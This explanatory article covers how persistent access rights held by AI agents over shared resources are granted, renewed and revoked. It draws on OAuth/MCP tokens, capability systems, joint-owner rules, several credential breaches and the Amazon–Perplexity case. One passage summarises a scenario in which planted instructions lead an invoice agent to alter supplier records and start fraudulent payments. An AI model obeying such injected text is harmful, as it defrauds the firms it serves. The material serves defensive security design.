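# Recording and revoking persistent permissions granted to AI agents over shared resources

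## What is a standing permission, and what makes a resource shared?

A standing permission is an access right that stays in force until it expires or someone revokes it, whether or not its holder is working on a task. Examples include an employee's login to a file server and a program's password to a database. Companies now also give such rights to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and take actions without a person approving each one. An agent whose job ended in March may still be able to read a company's customer records, change its code or draw on its account in November.

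Suppose a firm called Birch hosts a stock database in which some entries belong to Birch and others to a second firm, Ash. Ash runs a purchasing agent, and Birch has given that agent permission, until further notice, to have up to 100 units on reserve at any one time.

The database is a shared resource because more than one party has a claim on it or relies on it. Ash has a claim because it owns some of the entries. Birch's other customers own nothing in the database, but they rely on it because Birch cannot promise them units that the agent has reserved. A forgotten permission over a private file mostly affects the file's owner, while one over shared stock can harm people who had no part in granting it and may not know it exists.

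The protocols in common use assume that a single person gives consent. For example, OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one application access to their account at another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, found no popular protocol for an agent that works for a whole team whose members have different rights.

### Lists and capabilities

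The usual way to set out who may do what goes back to Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, who drew a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing that needs protecting. Each cell holds the kinds of access that the row has to the column. For Birch, part of this access matrix might look like this:

| | Stock entries | Reservations | Supplier prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's warehouse manager | read, write | read, create, cancel | read, write |
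| Birch's auditor | read | read | read |
| Ash's purchasing agent | read | create, up to 100 units | none |

The cells of Lampson's access matrix held only words such as "read" and "write". If a permission includes a numeric limit, whoever checks it must also keep a running count of the units already reserved.

Lampson also gave rules for changing the table. The owner of a thing can add rights to any cell in its column, and a holder can pass on only those rights that carry a mark called the copy flag. The basic rules did not let an owner take rights away, though most systems of the time did, and Lampson called the question unresolved. For those systems, the paper offers a further rule that lets an owner remove rights unless the access is marked "protected". One owner can use this mark to defend their access against another owner, which matters when two firms share a database.

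Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems seldom store the whole table and instead store its columns or rows. A column, kept at the resource, is an access control list. Birch's reservation service has a list of names and looks up the agent's name when a request comes in. A row, kept with the user, is a set of capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that by itself proves its presenter may have access. With capabilities, Birch gives the agent a token, and the service checks the token without looking anyone up.

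The two hold the same information on the day of the grant. They differ on the day Birch changes its mind.

With a list, Birch deletes one line and the agent's next request fails, if the service checks the list on every request. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, explains that checking a list on every access is slow, so a fast system checks once and keeps the result, and a change to the list does not affect results that running programs have already loaded. If Birch's service looks up the agent only when a session opens, the agent can keep reserving until the session closes or someone clears the stored result.

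With a capability, the agent stores the token, and there may be copies elsewhere. The grantor cannot disable a copy it cannot find, as *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems* explains. The holder may have given out more copies without asking, and the only way to list everyone with access is to search the whole system. The last resort is to destroy the resource, which also shuts out users the grantor still trusts. Birch's equivalent would be to change the key that signs all its tokens, which would invalidate every other customer's token along with the agent's.

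A capability can still be revoked. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the belief that it can't a myth, and describes a remedy that David Redell proposed in 1974. Birch gives the agent access to a small relay, which passes requests on to the reservation service, and keeps the relay's off switch. When Birch turns the relay off, the agent still has its token, but the token no longer works. Anyone to whom the agent passed the token loses access at the same moment.

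Miller and colleagues accept that the myth is true of capabilities that work like copyable keys, which the holder presents directly at the lock. A signed token that a service accepts on its signature alone is close to that case. Birch can therefore cut off a token cleanly only if, before issuing it, Birch set up something at its own end that it can later switch off.

Lists also have a drawback that agents make worse. Everyone on a list needs a stable name, which is hard to arrange when users keep appearing and disappearing. Miller and colleagues observe that, in practice, administrators therefore list broad accounts instead of individual running programs. Birch's list would probably have one line covering Ash's agent and every helper program it started, so Birch could only remove them all together. Many systems combine the two methods by checking a list once and then issuing a capability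 for later accesses, and they take on some of the weaknesses of both.

### The parties, the scope and the credential

Birch is the grantor, the party that gives the permission, and the agent is the grantee, which holds it. Ash is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. This is the legal sense of "principal", and the one Birch needs when working out whom to bill. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word for any entity that receives authorisations inside a computer system, which would make the agent itself the principal.

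The scope of a permission is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times it covers. The credential is the data, such as a token or key, that the agent presents to prove it holds the permission. The enforcement point is the component that allows or refuses the request, often a gateway in front of the service.

A valid credential can permit actions the grantor never allowed. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to one recipient. The system turns this permission into a credential for sending mail, and the mail service receives only the credential, so it cannot enforce the limits on content or recipient. Similarly, if the agent's token records only a right to create reservations, an enforcement point that checks only the token will accept a reservation for 5,000 units. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry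 guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), therefore calls for checks at the entrance, at every step of a chain, and at the final tool or database.

Delegation means passing all or part of a permission to another agent. For example, Ash's agent might give a helper the right to reserve 20 units of packing tape. Under the Coalition for Secure AI's rules, the scope should narrow with each delegation and must never exceed what the delegating party has.

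Limiting each agent separately is sensible, but it does not limit their combined total. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. The enforcement point can prevent this by keeping a shared count and, before each purchase, checking the allowance and reserving part of it in one indivisible step.

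Credentials also differ in what a thief can do with them. A bearer token works for anyone who has it, so a copy leaked into a log file works as well as the original. *RFC 9449*, a 2023 internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a remedy. The server ties a token to a public key when issuing it, and whoever uses the token must prove possession of the matching private key. A leaked token is then useless by itself, but if someone copies the whole agent, including its private key, the copy can pass the same test.

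### Standing permission, single-task permission and plain ability

Birch could have given the agent a much smaller permission, such as the right to reserve 40 units for one order within the next ten minutes. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this approach, which it calls "zero standing privilege." Agents hold no long-lived credentials and get access only when they need it.

Short-lived credentials do not make a permission temporary, though. If Birch's server issues a new ten-minute token whenever the agent asks for one, the agent can reserve stock at any time. As a practical test, a permission is standing if the agent can get its next credential without anyone making a new decision.

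Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, deliberately build the two layers into their design. The owner signs a long-lived delegation that names the agent, its maximum scope, how often it runs and a final expiry date. The agent cannot act on this delegation directly. At the start of each run, the system fetches the owner's current rules, then uses the delegation to produce a short-lived credential for that run. They chose this approach because no user is present when a scheduled agent starts work, and the rules may have changed since the last run. The owner can revoke permission in one place, and new rules apply from the next run without anyone reauthorising the agent. They reported no measurements of how well the design works.

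A persistent permission can also silently come to cover a purpose other than the one it was given for. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls this "privilege drift". Agents that start afresh for each task avoid it only because their permissions reset between tasks. The survey found that only 72 of the 435 works it covered dealt with authority at all.

Permission to act is different from the ability to act. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the list of available tools, which shows what an agent can invoke, from authorisation, which governs what it is allowed to do. Ash's agent might have a database password that lets it overwrite any entry, although Birch agreed only to reservations. It might also be allowed to make reservations but have no working connection. The difference matters most after a revocation. Birch can end the permission by emailing Ash, but the agent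 keeps the ability until someone changes the enforcement point.

### What agents change

A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Service accounts often have standing permissions, and these are often broader than the program needs. An ordinary program leaves much of the excess unused, because its code determines which calls it makes.

An agent has no such fixed list. As Zhou and Zhang explain, it puts its steps together while running, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read, and two plans for the same goal may need quite different permissions. The agent might do anything within its scope. In one scenario from the Coalition for Secure AI, an invoice agent has broad write access to the finance system. An attacker plants instructions for it to read, and it alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments. In *Accelerating the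 Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) pose an open question to the public about how to limit an agent to the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need.

Agents also create sub-agents, and each one lengthens the chain of authority. Because agents run for long periods, a sub-agent may still be working after the agent that started it has changed its plan. Operators also copy agents and update them in place. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* that if each copy inherits the full grant, two copies of an agent with a limit of 100 units can spend 200 between them.

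Agents still resemble older software in some ways. South treats an agent that calls an outside service as another client application, and finds that existing tools work well inside a single organisation while the user is present. Those tools may fall short when agents cross company boundaries and work unattended, as Ash's agent does every night, or when they serve several people at once.

Whatever mechanism Birch and Ash choose must establish four facts about the agent's right: who holds it, what it covers, whether it is still in force, and who can find that out. Birch can read the first three from a well-kept access list, as long as the list names the agent and not just "Ash", and Birch isn't relying on a result stored before an entry was deleted. Birch can read the scope from a signed token alone, but not how many copies exist or whether anyone has withdrawn the grant. Neither method settles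 the fourth fact, because Ash's auditor cannot see Birch's list, and neither can the customer waiting for the last 100 units.

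## How do agents get standing access, and why does it outlast the task?

Ash's purchasing agent needs a credential that Birch's service will accept before it can reserve anything. Either a person approves the agent through OAuth, or an administrator creates an account or key for it. Both kinds of access can last long after the job ends.

### One approval, many renewals

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. The current version dates from 28 July 2026 and uses OAuth for services that agents reach over the web. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps. At Birch they would go like this:

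1. The agent sends the reservation service a request without a token. The service refuses, and its reply lists the scope the agent needs and where to find the authorisation server, the component that issues tokens for the service.
2. The agent's software identifies itself to the authorisation server, preferably with a web address where the server can read a description of it.
3. The software makes up a random secret. It then opens a browser at the authorisation server and passes along a scrambled version of the secret, the scope it wants and the address of the service.
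4. A manager at Birch signs in and approves.
5. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the agent's software with a code.
6. The software trades the code and the original secret for an access token, and sometimes a refresh token as well. A thief who intercepted only the code could not use it.
7. The agent attaches the access token to every request it makes.

An access token usually works for a short time, often an hour or less. A refresh token lasts much longer and is used only to get new access tokens. When an access token expires, the agent's software sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new access token, without opening a browser or needing anyone's approval. If the manager approved the agent on 1 January and it has run every night since, it will have renewed its access more than 300 times by the end of November without anyone at Birch having to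 think about it.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that agents may keep working long after the user's first interaction, so refresh tokens, which renew their access, are particularly important for them. Companies have run background jobs this way for years, but agents may make the practice more common.

Birch does not have to allow it. The July version includes rules that Dawson (2026) proposed for refresh tokens. An agent's software may ask for a refresh token but must not assume it will get one, because the authorisation server decides whether to issue one. If Birch issued only access tokens, the agent would lose access within the hour and a person would have to approve it again.

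Access can also widen. When an agent needs something its token does not cover, the service replies with the missing scope and the agent requests a new token. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, the agent should request the new scope plus every scope it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other work. Suppose Ash's agent starts with permission to read stock levels, adds reservations in February, and adds cancellations in March to fix one mistaken order. Its later requests will also include cancellations. The procedure has no step for dropping a scope the agent no longer uses.

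### Service accounts and API keys

An API key is a long random string that a service accepts in place of a login. An administrator generates it once and pastes it into the agent's settings. Many keys have no expiry date, so the agent never has to request a renewal that the server could refuse.

A service account has a similar effect. The agent logs in as itself, so its access does not depend on any one employee. That is useful for a purchasing agent that runs at night, but it also means that the access continues when the employee who set it up leaves, and the departure does not prompt anyone to close the account.

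Authorisation is optional under the MCP specification. A tool that runs on the same machine as the agent should skip the OAuth steps and take its credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Those credentials are often API keys.

### Narrower credentials

Engineers have several ways to give an agent less than a general, lasting right.

Token exchange lets a service identify both the user and the agent acting for them. If a buyer at Ash has a login at Birch and the agent uses the buyer's token to make reservations at 3 a.m., Birch's log will show that the buyer made them. With token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, the agent's software submits one token for the buyer and one for the agent. It receives a new token that names the buyer as the person represented and the agent as the one acting.

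If the agent hands work to a helper, a further exchange can produce a token that names the helper as the current actor and keeps the agent in a nested record. Under the standard, though, a service may base its decision only on the user and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed just for information. Birch would also have to require tokens that name both the user and the current actor, because the standard allows tokens that name only the user.

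Under MCP's core specification, each token is for one service, and a service must not accept or pass on a token meant for another. If Birch's reservation service has to call a separate warehouse system, it needs a second token. This creates a need for something like token exchange, which the core specification does not list among the standards it builds on. The identity company Descope reports that the July release also made an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization official. The extension uses token exchange to turn an employee's company login into access to MCP services, under rules the employer sets centrally.

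Microsoft's identity service, Entra, gives each agent its own identity. An agent can act in its own right, which suits unattended work, or for a signed-in user. The agent's identity has no password or key. A parent record called a blueprint holds the credential and exchanges it for tokens for the agents created from it. A company can therefore tell its agents apart in the logs without managing a separate password for each. But the blueprint still has a standing credential, and a thief who copied it could get tokens for every agent created from that blueprint.

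A request can also name one action on one resource. OAuth scopes are normally short labels such as "files:write", and MCP's core specification still uses them. A 2023 standard, RFC 9396, lets the agent's software send a structured description instead, such as "reserve, packing tape, 40 units, order 1182". The person approving can see those details, and the token can carry them to the service. In SUDP, a research design by Zhou and Zhang, the user approves one operation written in a standard form. A separate custodian holds the credential, checks the approval and carries out the operation, so the agent never has a credential it could reuse.

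Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens whose permissions any holder can narrow but not widen. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can recover the key from the code.

Birch starts with a secret key K and gives the agent a token with an identifier and the code s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). Suppose the agent wants a helper to reserve 20 units of packing tape. It uses s₀ as the key for the first restriction, and the result as the key for the second:

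- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "packing tape only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most 20 units")

The agent gives the helper the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂. The helper can add a third restriction in the same way. It can't remove one, because it would need s₁ or s₀ and can't compute either from s₂. When the helper makes a request, Birch recomputes the chain from K and checks that the result matches and that the request meets every restriction.

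The agent can do all this without contacting Birch. That saves time, but Birch may not find out that the helper has access until the helper uses it. Checking a macaroon requires the same secret key that is used to create one. Later designs such as Biscuit use public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to create one.

These cryptographic methods don't determine which restrictions a task needs. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system in which agents pass each other macaroons, a type of access token, and software sets the scope according to the meaning of the task. The cryptography prevents an agent from widening the permission it receives, but that permission may be wrong from the start if a model misreads the task.

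### How well people choose

People also misjudge what an agent needs. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) reports a study of 203 adults in the United States who gave valid answers. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and made decisions in 20 scenarios from areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, they could share it always, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it. In five scenarios, the assistant also requested data the task did not need.

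Of the participants, 97.0% shared unneeded data at least once, and 90% did so on at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Most (91.1%) also withheld data that the task needed at least once. No one got every decision right, and only 18.7% got at least 90% of them right.

The "always share" option creates a standing permission, and 82.8% of participants chose it at least once. They chose it for 55.6% of decisions about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance, so they took some account of the stakes. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and in 30.2% of cases they agreed to share it always, so their mistakes could last.

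These rates come from imagined situations with no real data at stake. The researchers asked about privacy at the start and warned participants that the assistant might request too much, which probably made them more careful than usual. But the scoring was strict, and sharing even one harmless but unneeded item counted as a mistake. The study covered personal data, so Birch can't use it to estimate how often a warehouse manager would approve too large a reservation limit.

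### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers used the standing tokens of Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy data from many companies. Drift talks to visitors on its customers' websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to their Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and support records, and Drift kept OAuth tokens for these connections.

The attackers stole the tokens for customers' connections, so they did not have to trick the chat agent or persuade any customer to approve anything. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the security firm Mandiant's finding that the attackers had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a code-hosting service, between March and June 2025. They downloaded code and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's systems at Amazon's cloud service and took the tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) links the two stages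 to Salesloft's practice of keeping secrets for its cloud systems in GitHub.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the attack, describes how the attackers exported large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. They searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, so one stolen permission could lead to several more. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025).

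The short life of access tokens did not protect customers, because the attackers had also stolen refresh tokens. The tokens also worked from any internet address. Drift connected from a known set of addresses, while the attackers used others, including some on the Tor anonymity network. A customer that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have blocked the attackers' connections.

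Withdrawing access took several rounds. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Salesloft said at first that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a few Google accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every credential connected to Drift as compromised.

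Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. It had replaced the keys it managed centrally for OAuth connections, which invalidated all the affected tokens. It could not do the same for customers who had connected Drift with API keys, so they had to revoke those keys themselves at each outside service.

SpecterOps points out that few customers had probably thought of Salesloft's cloud as a way into their Salesforce accounts. According to Arcade, which sells authorisation tools for agents, an agent platform stores its users' refresh tokens in one place because it has to call other services while they are away. Arcade says the platform also tends to request broad access because it doesn't know which tools users will want later. Arcade has a commercial interest in this argument, but the Drift investigation supports its point about storage.

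### Two breaches in 2026

In June 2026, attackers broke into Klue, a market-research platform that connects to its customers' sales systems. According to Huntress (2026), a security company that was also a victim, they probably used a credential that Klue had created to test a connection to another product. Klue had abandoned the test but never disabled the credential. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, identifies it as a service-account credential in its *Cybersecurity Alert*.

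The attackers used it to install code that collected customers' OAuth tokens, then copied data from the customers' accounts. According to a timeline from the monitoring company Datadog, Klue noticed strange connections on 12 June, a day after the activity began, and revoked all its customers' OAuth credentials on 13 June. The response was much faster than in the Drift case, but more than a dozen organisations still confirmed they were affected.

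Vercel (2026), a company that hosts websites and applications, traced a breach it disclosed in April to Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used. Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer. The attackers took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and eventually read some Vercel customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys. Context.ai said the intruder appeared to have used a compromised OAuth token to get into Vercel's Google system, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

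Context.ai had found and blocked an intruder in its cloud systems in March, but it emerged only later that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens too. Vercel warned its customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not be enough, because anyone with the leaked keys might still be able to get into the systems those keys give access to.

### Issuing access per task

These breaches are the best argument for issuing access one task at a time. If an agent's credential covers one order and expires when the order is complete, no working credential is left for someone to find a year later. A thief who copies the agent's stored credentials overnight gets little or nothing. But per-task access would not have stopped the Klue attackers entirely. Code that collects tokens inside a platform can collect short-lived ones as they arrive, and a quick attacker could use each one before it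 expires.

Requesting access for each task also makes the work depend on the authorisation server, so if the server fails, work stops. If a person has to approve each request and Ash's agent places 30 orders a night, someone at Birch would have to answer 30 prompts overnight. Otherwise the orders would wait until morning, by which time other customers might have taken the stock. People also tire of frequent prompts, and Wu and colleagues argue that constant interruptions defeat the purpose of an agent.

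Their alternative is software that learns a user's preferences and answers requests for them. In their tests, it matched participants' choices 85.1% of the time. At that rate, it would get four or five of Birch's 30 requests wrong each night. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it answered only the requests it was most confident about, which leaves the rest for a person. The software also learned from the choices of people who often overshared, so a prediction that matched a person's choice could still share too much.

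Fixed rules can grant some access without anyone awake to approve it. Birch's server could issue a credential only when Ash has an open purchase order, limit it to the item and quantity on that order, and make it expire when the order closes. This is still a standing permission, because nobody makes a new decision each time, and anyone who could create false orders could exploit it. But a thief who copied the agent's credentials on a night with no open orders could not reserve anything.

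## Who may grant or revoke access to something several parties share?

Birch can issue a narrow credential for each order, but someone must first decide that Ash's agent may reserve stock at all. So far Birch has made that decision alone, but some of the database entries belong to Ash, so a permission over the whole database affects both firms' property.

### Four rules for joint owners

Joint owners can let any one of them decide, require everyone to agree, require some agreed number to agree, or let a decision stand unless one of them objects. The third rule differs from the first two only when there are more than two owners, so the example for that rule adds a third firm, Cedar, that also owns entries. The table applies each rule to a permission for Ash's agent to reserve up to 100 units from any owner's stock.

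| Rule | Granting the permission | Revoking it |
|---|---|---|
| Any owner may decide | Ash can let its own agent reserve Birch's stock. | Birch or Ash can cut the agent off at once. |
| All owners must agree | The agent gets access only if Birch and Ash both approve. | Ash can keep its agent connected by refusing to agree. |
| Two of three must agree | Ash and Cedar can let the agent in over Birch's objection. | Birch can remove the agent only if Ash or Cedar agrees. |
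| Any owner may veto | The agent gets access unless Birch or Ash objects by a deadline. | The agent loses access unless Birch or Ash objects by a deadline. |

Requiring every owner to agree and giving every owner a veto produce different results when an owner doesn't answer. If Birch's manager is on holiday, the agent gets no access when both owners must agree, but it does get access under a veto rule, which treats silence as consent.

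The owners can use different rules for granting and revoking access, and they probably should. A missing permission delays an order, while a permission that should not exist can tie up the stock overnight. Birch and Ash could therefore require both signatures to grant access and only one to revoke it.

That combination has a drawback too, because in a shortage Birch could cut off Ash's agent and sell the stock to someone else. The firms could instead let either owner suspend the agent for 48 hours. Access would then return unless both owners, or an arbitrator they chose in advance, confirmed the revocation.

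Australia has different rules for granting and revoking access to data from joint accounts. Its Consumer Data Right lets customers have a company send their data to another firm, and the scheme's *Joint account implementation guide* (2025) covers joint accounts at banks, energy companies and non-bank lenders. By default, one account holder can authorise sharing and the others count as having approved it, according to the Consumer Data Right's *Joint account* (2022). The holders can instead choose to require everyone's approval or to forbid sharing. Under either option that allows sharing, any of the other holders can withdraw approval at any time. The Data Standards Body's rules require the company to give each holder an online page for doing so.

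The scheme also makes it harder to loosen the account's sharing rule than to tighten it. In example screens from the Data Standards Body's *Joint account disclosure option management service* (2025), a holder can only propose turning sharing back on. An earlier version shows a holder turning sharing off alone.

Under the default option, a person who joins an existing account is treated as having approved any sharing already under way, according to the Consumer Data Right's *Removing a joint account holder*. If the stock database worked this way and Cedar bought into it later, Cedar would be treated as having approved Ash's agent, perhaps without knowing that it existed. The Australian rules cover only data sharing. Letting one owner authorise an agent that reserves stock is riskier, because the other owners can't use the stock it reserves.

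### Who can bypass the rule

Birch runs the server, so Birch can ignore whatever rule the owners agree on. *Commune* (Soriente, Karame and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for shared files in the cloud. Storage services give each file a single owner, who can delete it or shut out collaborators without asking them. Even if the service checks for several owners' approval, whoever administers the check can change it.

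Commune, a system for sharing files, has no central administrator. It splits each file into n encoded pieces and stores one in each owner's account. Any t pieces are enough to rebuild the file. Each owner controls access to their own piece, so a reader needs permission from at least t owners. A reader who keeps the encryption key but later loses access to too many pieces can't recover the file. Commune can't take back a copy that a reader has already saved.

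In a system like this, the rule for granting access also determines the rule for revoking it. If s owners currently support a reader and the threshold is t, s − t + 1 of them must withdraw to shut that reader out. For example, when all three owners support a reader and the threshold is two, two of them must withdraw. When everyone's support is necessary, one withdrawal is enough, and when any owner can grant access alone, every supporter has to withdraw. Lowering the threshold therefore makes access easier to grant but harder to revoke. The Australian scheme avoids this by treating withdrawal as a separate right.

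Birch and Ash could not simply move their database to Commune. Commune saves each change as a new version instead of overwriting the old one, and it has no single place to keep the running count that stops two agents from reserving the same box. They need a live server that someone has to run. Ash could ask for a contract and a log it can inspect, but those would only help Ash prove a violation after Birch had broken the rule.

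### When the user agrees and the platform refuses

The most common conflict is between the user of an account and the platform that runs it. Suppose Birch had never approved the agent, and Ash simply gave it the login that Ash's buyer uses. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that the law should sometimes protect Ash's choice:

1. The user already has the right to do the task. Ash's buyer can log in and reserve 40 units of packing tape by hand.
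2. An agent that does the same task for the user changes only how the user exercises that right. It gets no account or rights of its own.
3. Contracts cannot settle every question about automated use in advance, because agents, websites and security threats keep changing. Whoever decides the open questions has the upper hand once the others have spent money.
4. If the platform can refuse any agent, users and agent companies will invest too little in making agents work there. They know that the platform could later shut them out or demand a share of the gains. Economists call this hold-up.
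5. If users can bring any agent they like, agent companies will invest too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and on other people.
6. The law should therefore protect an agent that the user has authorised and that meets a safety standard someone can check. The platform should remain free to refuse any other agent.

The protection has limits. The agent must act in the user's name, do only what both the user's account and the user's instructions allow, and respect the platform's rate limits. It may not bypass security checks or expose other people's data outside the task. The user must be able to revoke the agent's authority without closing the account, and revocation must cancel the agent's credentials and stop any work in progress. Zhang and Xu want the user to separately confirm irreversible payments and legally binding submissions.

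The second premise is the easiest to dispute. A human buyer might check Birch's stock twice a day, while an agent could check it every second and reserve each box as it arrives. Rate limits address part of this difference, but if every customer's agent competes for the last 100 units, Birch is running a different kind of service from the one it built for people.

### What happens to the platform's investment

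The fourth and fifth premises rest on an economic model in which a user, an agent company and a platform each decide how much to invest, then bargain over the gains from working together. Zhang and Xu divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join.

The result depends on F, the amount that the user and the agent company could earn together if talks with the platform failed. When the platform can block the agent, F is zero. When the user has a right to bring the agent,

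F = λ B u^α a^β

where u is the user's investment and a is the agent company's. B sets the scale, λ (between 0 and 1) measures how well the agent works without the platform's cooperation, and α and β measure how much each investment matters. The right adds F/6 each to the shares of the user and the agent company and takes F/3 from the platform. Because F grows with u and a, both have a reason to invest more.

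The platform's own investment does not appear in F. The right gives the platform a smaller share but does not directly reduce what it earns from each further improvement to its systems. Those improvements become more valuable when the other two parties invest more, so the platform also invests slightly more. In the simulation, its investment is 1.16 when it controls access, 1.18 when users do, and 1.30 when the law protects only certified agents. The best level for all three parties together would be 2.35.

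Leaving the platform's investment out of F is hard to justify. An agent working in Ash's account uses Birch's servers and stock data even if Birch objects. If Birch improved them, F would probably rise, and Birch would have to give up a third of the increase. That would give Birch a reason to invest less, which the model excludes.

The simulation also gives only weak support for an unconditional right. The three parties lose 19.5% of the best possible total when the platform decides and 17.5% when the user does. With certification the loss falls to 9.5%, mainly because the standard makes the agent company invest almost twice as much. But Zhang and Xu use a single number for spending on safety and ability, so in their model a safety rule automatically produces a more useful agent, whereas in practice spending on audit logs may not make an agent a better shopper. Zhang and Xu also find that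 agent companies might need subsidies or other incentives to meet the best standard.

The model's numbers are illustrative and were not estimated from any real platform. Some of the results are also inconsistent. With the ideal investments, the model's formula gives a total output of about 16.8, but the reported total is 12.39.

### The platforms' reply

Amazon makes the platforms' case against two shopping agents: Perplexity's Comet, a browser with an AI assistant, and Meta's assistant Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse and began blocking Muse after Meta declined.

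Amazon objects on security grounds that Muse appears to collect and store customers' login details. Meta says it stores them securely and that the agent can use them without seeing them. The Salesloft Drift breach gives reason for concern because attackers who entered one agent company's systems could reach many customers' accounts elsewhere. Users may also be wrong about what they have agreed to. Kim (2026), in *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says*, reports a proposed class action alleging that Comet sent users' browsing histories to Perplexity after they had opted out. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

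Agents can also cost a platform money. Zhang and Xu accept that agents may add load to its servers and make fraud harder to spot. Agents may also ignore advertisements. Amazon sold about $68 billion of advertising in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon-Perplexity Lawsuit Heralds Start of Shop-Bot Wars*, and Perplexity accuses it of blocking agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

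Amazon's broadest claim is that a business may decide whom it deals with. Its spokesperson said shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports that Amazon alleged Comet instead presented itself as Google's Chrome browser.

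Identifying the agent places little burden on the user, and a platform that cannot tell agents from people cannot block a faulty agent without also blocking its owner. A general right to refuse agents is harder to defend on security grounds, because a platform could just as easily use it to block a safe agent that skips advertisements. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer independent auditors under public oversight, at least where the platform competes with agent companies. They expect platforms to know their own systems best but to have a conflict of interest, and government certifiers to be too slow.

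### Amazon and Perplexity in court

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order while the case continues, barring Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered the accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", Courthouse News reported. Chesney thought this probably broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

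On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains why the software's design mattered. Comet runs on the user's computer, which requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers themselves. The court concluded that it was the user, with a tool's help, who "accessed" Amazon.

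The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). But the judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

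The ruling therefore falls well short of the right that Zhang and Xu propose. It made hacking law harder for Amazon to use against Perplexity, but did not require Amazon to let any agent in. It may also shift legal risk onto customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Comet's users. He worries that if websites can create legal barriers just by writing terms, people may break them without knowing. But he also notes that Amazon had made its wishes clear, and that operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic.

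On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin reports that Amazon now relied on contract law instead of hacking law.

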